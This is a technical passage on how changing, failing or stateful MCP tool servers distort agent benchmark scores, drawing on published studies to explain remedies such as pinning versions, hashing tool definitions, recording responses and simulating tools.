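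Other counts give different rates because they cover different servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security survey of servers open to the internet, reports that 193 of 464 servers (41.6%) were unreachable about three days after an earlier check had found them. Many were short-lived deployments on shared hosting, which few evaluators would choose. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) reports that only 8,656 of 17,630 MCP marketplace entries (49.1%) were valid, and the rest were abandoned, placeholders or otherwise unusable. Widely used servers backed by a company probably last much longer than these averages suggest, but none of the three studies measured them separately.

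### How often tools change

Liu and colleagues also studied servers published as packages on npm. They compared successive releases of 515 servers, which had 9,273 versions and 6,436 distinct tools between them. By the latest version, the authors had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first version and deprecated 22.1%. In total, 54.6% of the original tools had changed or gone. (The paper's introduction calls all of these "deleted or replaced", but the larger share were modifications.)

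These figures cover each server's whole published history, which averages 18 versions. They don't give the chance of a change between two runs a month apart, which depends on how often the server's author publishes. Servers also tended to grow over time, with more tools, more parameters and longer descriptions.

On npm, the most common changes were reworded tool descriptions and new tools. Servers on Smithery more often had reworded parameter descriptions and new optional parameters. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because operators of hosted servers avoid larger changes to keep the service running. A harness that compared saved tool lists would catch all four kinds of change, which were the most frequent in the two samples.

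A tool server can stop working even if nobody changes its code. Liu and colleagues downloaded 1,461 npm packages, but only 515 servers remained in their sample after they removed those they could not deploy. Old releases often failed because a web address no longer worked or because other software the server relied on had changed.

### What harness users report

Zhao and colleagues looked at outside dependencies from the harness's side in a study published in May 2026. They collected 19,638 issues (bug reports, feature requests and questions) posted on the GitHub pages of 57 evaluation harnesses up to 6 January 2026. Two researchers labelled a random sample of 377 by hand. The team then adjusted a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 until it agreed closely with those labels, and used it on the rest. It identified 16,560 issues about running evaluations.

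External dependency breakage, in which a change or outage in someone else's library, API or service breaks something that used to work, was the main cause of 7.56% of these issues, or about 1,250. During installation and set-up, it accounted for 20.1% of issues. In one typical case, `pile_freelaw`, a dataset used by lm-eval, became unavailable after a change on the platform that hosted it, and evaluations failed although nobody had changed the local code.

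Remote model APIs also caused many problems, including failed logins, changed addresses and request limits. These made up 48.5% of the issues with preparing a model for testing, which is only one category of harness issues.

The study can't show how often tool servers break evaluations, because it has no category for them. A report about a broken tool server could fall under external dependency breakage, which also covers Python packages and datasets. Only 28.1% of the harnesses supported interactive agents, so many of them had little use for a tool server.

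GitHub issues also leave out problems that nobody notices. A missing dataset usually stops the run, and someone reports it, but a reworded tool description might lower a score by two points, which looks like ordinary variation between runs. Only 8.8% of the harnesses could automatically compare a new result with earlier ones and warn of a decline.

### How much changed tools affect scores

Liu and colleagues tested this directly with 123 servers, 1,272 tools and 201 tasks. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the servers' code over five rounds, applying one of 11 "mutation operators" in each round. Some of these add, remove or replace tools, some alter parameters, and some only reword descriptions. Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, wrote test cases to check that the altered tools still worked.

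Twelve models then attempted the same tasks on the original servers, on the servers after three rounds of changes, and on the servers after all five rounds. Each task kept the same assigned servers, so the models did not have to search for them. DeepSeek-Chat rated how well each model completed its tasks from 1 to 10.

| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
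| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 6.40 | 5.72 | −10.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| o3 | 5.79 | 5.07 | −12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.46 | 4.13 | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.93 | +2.3% |
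| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

The declines are relative to each model's score on the original servers. GPT-5.4 lost 0.99 points from a score of 7.23, a decline of 13.7%. Since the scores are average marks from a judge, this does not mean that GPT-5.4 failed 13.7% more tasks. Three models did not decline, and two of those, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3.5-9B, did so badly on the original servers that their scores had little room to fall.

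Drift can badly distort a comparison between models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored almost the same on the original servers, and again after five rounds. But if one laboratory had tested GPT-5.4 on the original servers and another had tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the changed ones, GPT-5.4 would have appeared to lead by more than a point. Testing all models on the same day avoids this error, but the ranking may still depend on the day. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly behind both models at first and about half a point ahead of them at the end.

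Two of the failures show how a harmless-looking update can disrupt a task. In one, GPT-5.4 had to find train tickets from Hangzhou to Beijing. After an update added optional minimum and maximum prices, the model set both to 0, found no trains and kept repeating the mistake. Its score fell from 10 to 4.

In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to publish a web page listing the five latest papers on a topic. The description of its `fetch_url` tool had changed to mention a "configurable request body". The model added two invalid settings to the web address, failed to get the list and published a page of old papers instead. There was only one run of each version, so the new wording may not have caused the error.

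Across the three strongest models, planning errors and reasoning errors each rose by roughly 35%. The paper reports increases of 34.1% and 35.6%, but its introduction and results assign these figures to opposite error types. Invalid calls and poor choices of tool did not increase significantly. The models could still use the tools, but they more often organised the steps badly or misread the results.

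### Which changes hurt most

Liu and colleagues estimated how much each operator changed the average mark:

| Type of change | Effect on the mark |
|---|---|
| Add a tool | −0.96 |
| Add a tool and reword related descriptions | −0.90 |
| Reword a tool's description | −0.81 |
| Remove a tool | −0.13 |
| Remove parameters | +0.08 |
| Replace a tool | +0.10 |

These estimates are rough because, when several operators had affected a server, the researchers divided the change in score equally among them. They could therefore have attributed part of a harmful change's effect to a harmless one.

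Removing a tool had a small effect, but Claude Opus 4.5 was instructed to move the deleted tool's main function into another tool. Replacement tools also had to cover what the old ones did. The experiment did not test tasks that become impossible to complete, which may happen when an author withdraws a tool for good.

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested some of the same changes separately on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. On 300 tasks, adding one distracting tool with a similar description lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. Changing descriptions lowered it by 1.3 points, and changing parameters, mainly their names, lowered it by 0.7. The last two effects may be noise, since the model's accuracy on the unchanged tools varied by one point between runs.

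Both studies found that adding tools hurts performance, but they disagree about the effect of changing descriptions. This may be because Chattopadhyay and colleagues made mild edits, such as adding an outdated example, while Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote whole descriptions in the other study. The effect of the extra tool may also be unusually large in the smaller study, because each task originally offered only one tool. The score of GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, fell only from 86.5% to 84.0% on a different set of 200 tasks, even with three distracting tools and more changes to the descriptions and parameters.

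Renaming a parameter can also cause a scorer to mark a correct call as wrong if the reference answer still uses the old name. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared each call with a reference answer, so they had to update the reference whenever they renamed a parameter. τ-bench avoids this problem because it checks the final state of the database instead of the wording of the call.

### Changes written by a language model

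Claude Opus 4.5, rather than real developers, wrote the updates in the main experiment of *MCPEvol-Bench*. Its prompt called for "maximum functional/contextual changes" within a server's existing purpose, whereas many real releases fix one bug or reword one sentence. Five rounds of these updates could change a server more than it normally changes between two evaluations. However, Liu and colleagues left out servers that need an access key, and they note that companies often maintain these and update them more frequently.

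The first of two checks on realism used three models to measure how similar the artificial code changes were to real updates. The artificial changes resembled real updates much more than randomly paired updates resembled each other. This suggests that the changes look like a developer's work, but not that they are typical in size or frequency.

The second check used 50 real older releases and 86 tasks. Scores were lower on the older releases than on the current ones, by 12.3% for GPT-5.4, 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. These gaps are close to the simulated declines, which makes the main result more credible. But because the models did worse on the older software, the check shows only that the release affects the score, not that updates make tools harder to use.

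The way the researchers made the tasks could explain both results. They generated the tasks from one version of the tools and kept only those that seemed solvable with that version, so any other version, older or newer, may suit the tasks less well. If so, part of the decline reflects how much the tools differ from the version used to make the tasks, and a model's score could fall even if the new tools were better for ordinary users.

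## How live data, leftover state and failed calls alter scores

A tool server can return different results from one run to the next even when its code hasn't changed. It may read data that changes every hour, keep records from an earlier run, or reject a call because another run has used up a quota.

### Live data

DynamicMCPBench shows how quickly tool results go out of date. Kamiński and colleagues repeated the tool calls from 246 of its reference solutions, with no model involved. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% returned the recorded result, 67% succeeded but returned something different, and only 0.4% failed because of a changed interface or missing data.

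The share of unchanged results depended heavily on the subject. It was 90% for developer tools, whose content has version numbers and rarely changes, but 19% for science and health servers and 25% for government statistics. Law and compliance servers received 46% of the calls, so a different mix of servers could give a different overall figure.

Matching the recording is also a strict test, because a page with a new view count would presumably fail it even if the answer to the task was still the same. The 67% is therefore an upper limit on how often live data would have made a fixed reference answer out of date. When the reference answer is out of date, the harness marks an answer based on current facts as wrong.

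### Records left by earlier runs

τ-bench restores its shop's database before every attempt. Suppose a harness skipped this step, and the first attempt at Mei Davis's task succeeded. On the second attempt, the order already has a return on it. The database check would pass even if the model did nothing. But the model might fail the check on its messages, because it has no reason to work out refunds for a return that already exists. Leftover records can thus push a score in either direction.

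In *MCPVerse*, a benchmark by Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), the scoring script for one task checks that a folder contains two text files, `alpha.txt` and `beta.txt`, with the right contents. If the files remained from an earlier run, every later model would pass.

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts each run from one of 38 prepared states, such as a Notion template or a code repository with a realistic history. Its 127 tasks use Notion, GitHub, a file system, a PostgreSQL database and Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser. After the model finishes, a script checks the final state, and the harness then resets everything.

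Wu and colleagues ran the whole benchmark four times. In September 2025 the best model, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, succeeded in 52.56% of single attempts. It solved 68.50% of the tasks at least once in four attempts but only 33.86% all four times. The resets make leftover files an unlikely reason for that gap, but other outside causes remain possible because Notion and GitHub are remote services that could have been slow or unavailable during one of the runs.

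### Parallel runs and rate limits

Harnesses often run many tasks at once to save time. If the runs share an account, one model can change an order while another is reading it. Giving each run its own copy of the data prevents this, but a remote service may still limit requests from one account or network address.

In an early version of the rerun by Kamiński and colleagues, nine of ten Wikipedia tasks failed because their own software sent too many requests. Without that diagnosis, the failures would have looked like a fault at Wikipedia. They fixed the problem by assigning each server to a single worker, so that no server received two requests at once. Evaluators should therefore log how many tasks ran in parallel, since doubling the number could lower the score.

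Overloaded services can also fail without reporting an error. Kamiński and colleagues used language models to check the quality of new tasks, and one model provider sometimes sent empty replies with a success status code. Their software counted these as rejections and approved only 417 of 915 tasks (46%). After they changed it to retry empty replies, the approval rate in their largest run was 74%.

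### Time limits, location and computing resources

A slow server can make a task fail by using up its time limit. Wu and colleagues allowed each run one hour and 100 turns. If a server took an extra minute on each of 17 calls, the delays would use up 17 of the 60 minutes.

A limit on turns can also lower scores when calls fail, because the model spends turns repeating them. Yin, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested different limits in *LiveMCP-101*, where the longest reference solution takes 15 tool calls. Models still did better when the limit rose from 15 rounds to 25, which Yin and colleagues attribute partly to the extra room for recovering from errors.

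The location of the test harness can also affect scores. One LiveMCP-101 task is to help plan a trip to a basketball game "exactly 60 days from today (local time)". Today's date is often different in Tokyo and California, so the target date can depend on where the harness runs. Search and map services may adjust their results to the caller's region, and some websites block traffic from data centres. Evaluators can set the time zone and region explicitly and record both.

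The computer that runs a test can have a large effect on the score. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared runs of the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. At the strictest setting, the system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources. The loosest setting had no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at the strictest setting to 0.5% at the loosest, and the score rose by 6 percentage points.

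Fewer crashes explain only part of the rise. Tripling the allowance cut errors to 2.1% without clearly changing the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Raising it further cut errors by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. The looser limits had made the test easier by letting the model use methods that need more resources, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

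These experiments did not involve MCP servers, but a local tool server running in the model's container uses some of the same memory, so adding one could have the same effect as a tighter limit. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

### How failed calls lower a score

Suppose a task needs n tool calls, each call works with probability p, and any failed call ruins the run. If the model would otherwise succeed at a rate s, the harness measures

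measured rate = s × pⁿ

Models in MCPMark made an average of 17.4 tool calls per task. If each call independently works 99% of the time, about 84% of 17-call runs finish without a failed call (0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84). If one failed call is enough to fail the task, a true success rate of 60% would be measured as about 51%.

Retries can recover nearly all of this loss. If the harness retries each failed call once and the two attempts fail independently, both fail with probability 0.01², or 0.0001. The measured rate is then 0.6 × 0.9999¹⁷ ≈ 59.9%.

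The calculation assumes that every task needs the same number of calls, that every call is equally reliable, and that failures are independent of each other and of whether the model would have succeeded. Real failures often come in clusters. In the rerun by Kamiński and colleagues, for example, 7 calls to security servers succeeded and 69 failed. If all failures fell in 1% of the runs, a true success rate of 60% would be measured as 59.4% even without retries. But clustering makes a quick retry less useful, because the server may still be down. If half of all retries failed, the measured rate would be about 55%.

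The assumption that any failure is fatal is too pessimistic for models that can retry or find another tool, but 99% reliability may be too optimistic for a varied collection of public servers. Kamiński and colleagues had 938 completed calls and 320 that failed for reasons they couldn't establish, about a quarter of the combined total. Their own set-up may have caused some of these failures.

Even if calls fail at the same rate for every model, failures lower a model's score more when it makes more calls. Kimi K2 averaged 26 calls per task in MCPMark. Under the same assumptions, a model with a true success rate of 60% would score about 46% if it made 26 calls per task and 54% if it made 10.

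Failed calls affect measures of consistency even more. With 17 calls per attempt and no retries, a model that would otherwise always solve a task would pass all four attempts only about half the time (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50).

Failed calls might explain some of the differences between services in MCPMark. GPT-5 succeeded in 76.19% of attempts with PostgreSQL and 57.50% with the file system, which both run locally, but only 47.83% with GitHub and 41.96% with Notion, which are remote. Wu and colleagues suggest that models have seen less training data for remote services. Unreliable connections could also contribute, and MCPMark's breakdown of failures has no category for service outages. Low scores aren't limited to remote services, though, since GPT-5 scored only 43.00% with Playwright, which runs locally.

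### Whether to count a failed call against the model

Which failed calls should count against a model depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A shop deciding whether to deploy a model with a particular return service should count every failure, because customers don't get their refunds whether the model or the service is at fault. Someone comparing two models' abilities should count only the failures that the models caused, for instance by sending invalid parameters or far too many requests.

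Recovery from errors is a harder case, because a capable model should notice a temporary failure and try again. Random outages are a poor test of this, since one model may face many and another none. An evaluator who wants to measure recovery can cause the same failures for every model.

The simplest remedy is to drop the affected runs, but this can bias the score. Long tasks involve more calls, so they are more likely to include a failed one, and they also tend to be harder. Across the 24 models that Kamiński and colleagues tested, accuracy was 39% on tasks that needed one or two tools and 13% on those that needed five or more. Dropping the affected runs would therefore leave an easier set of tasks. Anthropic's finding that most crashed runs would have failed anyway also suggests this.

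Missing tasks also make a score less certain. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

If a tool call fails, the evaluator should rerun the whole task from a clean state. Repeating only the failed call is less safe if that call changes data, because a refund, for example, may have gone through even though the reply timed out. The evaluator should choose the rerun rule before seeing any scores, apply it to every model, and publish the number of reruns.

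### Variation between days and between runs

If an outage or a busy server affects every run on the same afternoon, repeating the test that afternoon won't reveal the problem. The model's own provider can cause similar variation. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in its average score, and the swing from peak to trough was about 14% of the full scale. They suspect that providers take shortcuts that lower quality when their servers are busy, but did not test this. The study covers one model and one problem, so other tests may vary less.

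*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about 100 everyday tests on a range of models once a day from 17 to 31 August 2026. The top three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, often swapped places. With only one run per day, the results can't separate real changes between days from ordinary randomness between runs, and a different result on a single test shifts a model's score by about one percentage point.

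Random variation between runs can be large on a single task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations of between 0.7 and 1.8 points between full runs of SWE-bench Verified.

To separate the two sources, let σ_day be the standard deviation between days and σ_run the standard deviation between runs on the same day. For m days with r runs on each, the variance of the average score is

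σ²_day / m + σ²_run / (m × r)

More runs on the same day reduce only the second term. Suppose, for illustration, that σ_day is 3 points and σ_run is 2 points. The actual size of the day effect will depend on the servers.

| Schedule | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 runs on one day | 5 | 3.1 points |
| 20 runs on one day | 20 | 3.0 points |
| 1 run on each of 5 days | 5 | 1.6 points |
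| 2 runs on each of 5 days | 10 | 1.5 points |
| 1 run on each of 10 days | 10 | 1.1 points |

Spreading five runs over five days roughly halves the error without adding model calls, while running the test 20 times in one day barely reduces it. NIST gives similar advice about calibrating instruments in its statistics handbook, noting that extra measurements do little to reduce uncertainty if day-to-day changes dominate.

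An evaluator can estimate the two standard deviations by running the test r times a day, with r at least 2, for several days. The spread within each day gives σ_run. The variance of the daily averages is σ²_day + σ²_run / r, so subtracting the second term leaves σ²_day. With only five days of data, the estimate of σ²_day is rough.

The formula also assumes that the days are independent. A week-long outage would break this assumption, and so would the weekly rhythm that Tschisgale and Wulff found. Varying the hour and the day of the week helps.

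### Running models side by side

Testing models on the same days protects a comparison from day-to-day variation as well as from tool drift. Suppose two models each run once a day for five days, with the same standard deviations as above. If they run in different weeks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.3 points. If they run on the same five days, and each day affects them equally, the day effects cancel and the standard error falls to 1.3 points.

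The harness can give the first task to every model, then the second task to every model, and so on, which keeps the models' calls close together in time. This works best for disruptions to the tool servers, because all the models share them. A slowdown at one model's provider affects only that model, so its effect does not cancel out when the models are compared.

The order of models within each round should be random, because a model that always goes first might use up a quota or leave data in a cache for the others. This precaution is familiar from tests of computer speed. *Duet Benchmarking* (2020) cites work by Abedi and Brecht, who found that the order of trials affected the conclusions of cloud experiments and proposed randomizing it. The test software in *A Multi-faceted Analysis of the Performance Variability of Virtual Machines* (2023) shuffles its benchmarks before every trial for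 the same reason.

### Scoring answers that change

Interleaving makes comparisons fairer, but the harness still needs a correct answer to compare with. Three benchmarks handle changing answers in different ways:

| Benchmark | Size | Standard for success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPVerse, by Lei and colleagues | 250 tasks, 65 servers | An answer that a script fetches at the time of the test, for time-sensitive tasks | GPT-5: 68.1% (October 2025, with only the servers each task needs) |
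| LiveMCP-101, by Yin and colleagues | 101 tasks, 41 servers | The output of a reference agent that runs at the same time | GPT-5: 58.42% (2025) |
| DynamicMCPBench, by Kamiński and colleagues | 750 tasks, 121 servers | Required tool calls and values in the record of the run | Qwen3.7-max: 51.2% (July 2026, success in all three of three attempts) |

The scores aren't comparable, because the tasks and measures differ. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the two 2025 studies.

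When an MCPVerse task asks for time-sensitive information, such as a flight schedule, a script looks up the current answer and a language model judges whether the tested model's answer means the same thing. For tasks that change files, scripts check the result directly. Someone has to write and maintain a script for each time-sensitive task, and the script can fail like any other program that uses a live service. Lei and colleagues avoided writing tasks for services such as Gmail and Notion because such tasks would be difficult to score automatically.

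In LiveMCP-101, each task comes with a plan that lists the correct tool calls. Experts spent about 120 hours revising these plans. GPT-4.1 follows the plan to produce a reference output while the tested model attempts the task without seeing the plan, and a language model judge compares the two outputs. The judge's ratings of the results agreed closely with those of human experts, with a weighted kappa above 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement).

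The reference agent and the model read the data at different times. One task asks for the five most recently opened issues in the Kubernetes software project. If someone opens an issue after the reference agent's search and before the model's, the two lists will differ even though both are correct. The reference run can also fail. The plans average 5.4 calls, so if each call works 99% of the time and nothing is retried, about 5% of reference runs would include a failed call. For the longest plan, the figure would be about 14%.

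**Effect checkpoints.** DynamicMCPBench checks what the model did instead of comparing its answer with a reference. In one task, the model must compare Apple, Microsoft and Google. The checkpoints include a request for quarterly earnings and a request for one year of price history, which the model can make with either of two tools. No checkpoint contains a share price, so the task remains valid when prices change. A task can also list forbidden actions, such as deleting the wrong record.

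In this example, a model could fetch the right figures, misreport them and still pass, because the only check on its final message is for the companies' names and a few terms such as "earnings". The scorer is too strict in other ways. Human annotators who reviewed its verdicts on one model agreed with 95% of the passes but would have passed half of the runs it failed (230 of 461), so the absolute scores are probably too low.

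Checkpoints still can't help if a server is down or a search no longer returns what the task needs. Kamiński and colleagues gave every model recorded responses for their published ranking, because scores from live responses would have depended on the test date and on which subjects a model's tasks happened to cover.

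## Keeping tools fixed by pinning, recording or simulating them

Kamiński and colleagues saved the tool responses beforehand, so they could give every model the same ones. Recording is one of several ways to stop tools changing between runs. An evaluator can also pin the server's code to one version, check its tool definitions for changes, or replace the server with a simulation. Methods that keep more of a tool fixed tend to make it less like the services a deployed model would use.

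### Pinning a server's code

Specifying an exact version in a server's start command pins the server's own code but not its libraries, because package authors often accept a range of library versions and the installer picks one when it runs.

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) installed 16 public MCP servers at exact versions and sent the same requests to 59 of their tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses although no server's version number had changed. Three of the seven changed when the team reinstalled some servers at the same versions. The development kit used by those servers accepts either of two major releases of a schema-checking library, and the reinstall fetched version 4.4.3. Only the wording of error messages changed, but a model relies on error messages to correct its calls. The team had not saved a list of the installed libraries, so it could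 not identify the version that 4.4.3 replaced.

A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version of every library, usually with a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated office and consumer services, uses one to fix the version of every Python library.

A container image fixes more of the software, because it also includes the language runtime and system programs. Its digest is a hash of the image, so any change to the image produces a different digest. A tag such as `latest` is less reliable, since its owner can move it to another image. Evaluators should also keep a copy of the image, because they can't recover it from the digest if the publisher deletes it.

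| What the evaluator pins | What stays the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Package version | The server's own code | Libraries, runtime, system programs, outside data |
| Lock file | The server's code and its libraries | Runtime, system programs, outside data |
| Container digest | Everything in the image | Settings, files shared with the host, outside data |

Changes on the host can be hard to spot. After 69 days, a file server in Chen and colleagues' test began listing two permitted directories instead of one. Renaming a folder on the host had left a symbolic link in the server's path, so the server also listed the link's target. The team left this tool out of its count of seven.

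Evaluators also need to pin the version of the program that runs the model. Yang and colleagues tested models inside agent programs such as OpenHands and OpenClaw, and updates to these programs often broke evaluation code that had worked the day before. They pinned the versions and published them with their patches.

### Why pinning cannot freeze an outside service

The other four tools that changed all relied on outside services. Three reported the weather, so their results were bound to change. The fourth recommended pages from the documentation of Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Chen and colleagues measured how far its responses had moved from the originals on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, ignoring details such as timestamps. The distance was 0.10 after one day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55 days, and it stayed there until the test ended on day 77. The server's version and the requests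 stayed the same throughout, and two other tools on the same server did not change.

Pinning the local server with a lock file or a container digest would not have helped, because that server only forwards the request and formats the reply. The recommendations come from a service that the evaluator doesn't control. The Google Maps server in Inspect's documentation has the same limitation. If the server itself is remote, the evaluator can't pin its code either.

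### Detecting changed definitions

An evaluator who can't pin a server can at least make sure that its tool definitions don't change unnoticed. The following procedure compares them with a saved hash:

```
tools  = empty list
cursor = none
repeat
    page   = tools/list(cursor)        # with the client's cache off
    tools  = tools + page.tools
    cursor = page.nextCursor
until there is no cursor

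if two tools have the same name: start again
sort tools by name
text = canonical_json(tools)
hash = SHA-256(text)
if hash differs from stored_hash:
    stop the run, or label it "definitions changed"
```

The cursor is the marker that a server returns when there are more pages to fetch. A repeated name suggests that the list changed while the harness was fetching it. Canonical JSON always writes the same data the same way, with fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces, so a server's formatting doesn't affect the hash. SHA-256 is a standard hash function.

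The harness should run the check before and after the evaluation, and save the full text as well as the hash, because the hash alone can't show what changed. If the check finds a change, stopping the evaluation makes sense when the new score has to be comparable with an old one. A leaderboard that uses live servers might never finish under that rule, so it could label the results instead.

Because the procedure ignores the order of tools and fields, the harness should give the model the sorted version too. The server's optional `instructions` need their own hash.

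Like any comparison of tool lists, the hash misses changes in what the tools do. Chen and colleagues replaced servers with altered versions that had identical definitions, then ran an agent on 16 tasks. In 15 of them, the agent received at least one value that the original server would not have returned, but its success rate did not reveal the problem.

Their remedy is to save a server's responses to a set of test requests and compare them with new responses before trusting the tool. In the first of three runs, this cut the number of wrong values from 93 to 20 and blocked 102 calls. It blocked nothing when the servers were genuine. If a tool has changed for a fraction φ of possible requests, the chance that m random test requests all miss the change is

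(1 − φ)^m

If a change affects 15% of requests, eight test requests would miss it about 27% of the time (0.85⁸ ≈ 0.27). Two of the ten altered tools in the experiment passed every time, because none of the saved requests triggered the altered behaviour. Tools that change data need a fresh copy of the server for each check, because otherwise the test requests alter later responses and might issue a real refund.

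*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), an 89-day study of descriptions in the MCP registry, found that checking mainly the servers that have changed before misses too many changes to the others. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text and regularly checking every server.

### Recording and replaying responses

Record and replay fixes the data as well as the code. The harness saves each response under a key, and when a later run produces the same key, it returns the saved response without contacting the server. The benchmark StableToolBench, which Guo and colleagues built to replace ToolBench's unstable services, uses this key:

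(category, tool, API name, arguments)

Replay works well for a dictionary or a table of past election results, because the same request should always get the same response. It fails when the correct response depends on what happened earlier. Suppose a model looks up Mei Davis's order, processes her return and looks up the order again. The two lookups have the same key, so replay would return the old record, making it look as if the return had failed. A model waiting for a long job to finish could also read "pending" forever.

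One solution is to include the earlier calls in the cache key. *TVCACHE* (2026), a system for training agents, reuses a result only if the whole sequence of calls before it matches. If it has no match and no saved copy of the state, it runs the entire sequence again in a new sandbox. Developers can mark tools that don't change the state, so that an extra lookup doesn't prevent a match. Including the earlier calls is more accurate, but the evaluator must be able to restart the tool from a known state, which rules out most live services.

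Dates can stop a request from matching the recording. A model asked to find a flight for tomorrow will write one date in June and another in December, so the June recording won't contain the December request. The harness can avoid this by giving the model a fixed date and setting the sandbox's clock to match. Random identifiers cause less trouble. If replay returns the saved reply to `create_basket`, the model receives the old handle and uses it in its next call, which then also matches the recording.

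### When a model makes a call that nobody recorded

Suppose an evaluator records the comic book question from Inspect's documentation with an older model, which makes this call:

```
search_places({ "query": "comic book store London" })
```

The reply lists several shops, and the evaluator uses it to write the reference answer. A new model then attempts the task and makes this call:

```
search_places({ "query": "best comic shops in central London" })
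```

The arguments are different, so the harness finds no saved response. The new search is at least as sensible as the old one, and the live service would probably have returned many of the same shops. What the model reads now depends on the harness:

| What the harness does | What the new model reads | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Returns an error | A message that there is no result | The model may give up, or use turns guessing the older model's wording |
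| Calls the live service | Today's shops | A correct answer may not match the older reference |
| Returns the closest saved response | The shops from the older search | Fair in this case, but the closest match could have been a search for shops in Leeds |
| Asks a language model for a response | A plausible list of shops | The shops may not exist |

Recordings can therefore favour the models used to make them. StableToolBench's recording had 164,980 responses in February 2024. It covered about 97% of calls from models that had helped to fill it, but between 76% and 91% of calls from newer models. Coverage was lower with a search strategy that explores several branches, presumably because this leads to more unusual calls.

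These differences grow over a whole task. Suppose a task needs ten calls and each has the same independent chance of matching the recording. At the older models' hit rate of 97%, the chance that all ten responses come from the recording is 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%. At the new model's hit rate of 76%, it is about 6%, so about 94% of its runs would include at least one response from another source.

The size of a recording is a poor guide to its coverage. An earlier version of StableToolBench's recording had 92% as many responses as a later one but covered only about 35% of the calls. Evaluators should publish the hit rate for each model, meaning the share of its calls that the recording covers. They should also give the recording a version number and use the same version for every model they compare.

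If StableToolBench has no saved response, it calls the real service, and if that fails, it has a language model generate a response. It saves the result either way, so a generated response can become part of the recording, and later models will receive it as if it were real. The log should mark generated responses.

*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of trip planning for groups, uses a larger recording, with 253,533 responses from ten tools. If a call has no exact match, the harness finds the eight most similar saved calls and gives them to a language model as examples for writing a new response. The tool for finding places has about 86,000 saved responses, but the one for searching along a route has only 259, so the model has to write responses for it more often.

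### Simulating tools with a language model

A simulator can respond to any call, so it can cover the calls that a recording lacks. StableToolBench's simulator was GPT-4 Turbo, which received the tool's documentation and up to five real responses as examples. With the simulator in place, Guo and colleagues disabled half of the working tools without significantly changing the scores.

They also had three people compare real and simulated responses from 70 APIs. The three could not reliably tell them apart, and when they had a preference, they more often mistook the simulated response for the real one. In a separate check, a reviewer judged 90% of 50 simulated responses reasonable given the documentation.

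These tests measure whether the simulator's responses are plausible, not whether they are accurate. Guo and colleagues argue that a simulator asked about today's weather only needs to give a reasonable temperature. This is fair if an evaluation tests whether a model chooses the right tool and uses its result. It works less well if the model compares two sources, because two invented temperatures may disagree.

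The simulator can also change. When GPT-4 Turbo was the tested model, it scored from 73.2% to 77.3% depending on the simulator's version and temperature. Guo and colleagues consider this variation acceptable given the noise in scoring, but a four-point difference could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models.

Their successor, MirrorAPI, is a small open model trained to imitate real services (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*). Its training data consisted of 95,272 requests and responses from 7,437 APIs, some of them synthetic. Evaluators can keep their own copy of the model, which no provider can change. The table compares simulated responses with real ones using BLEU, which measures shared word sequences and gives a perfect match a score of 100.

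| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | MirrorAPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New calls to APIs in the training data | 10.0–14.8 | 12.1–15.9 | 74.2–86.3 |
| Successful calls to other APIs | 13.4 | 19.2 | 35.6 |
| Failed calls to other APIs | 10.7 | 8.4 | 89.9 |

MirrorAPI is much better on services it has seen, but its advantage is smaller for successful calls to services it hasn't seen. BLEU is also a crude measure, because a response with one wrong price would score almost perfectly and a correct response in different words would score badly.

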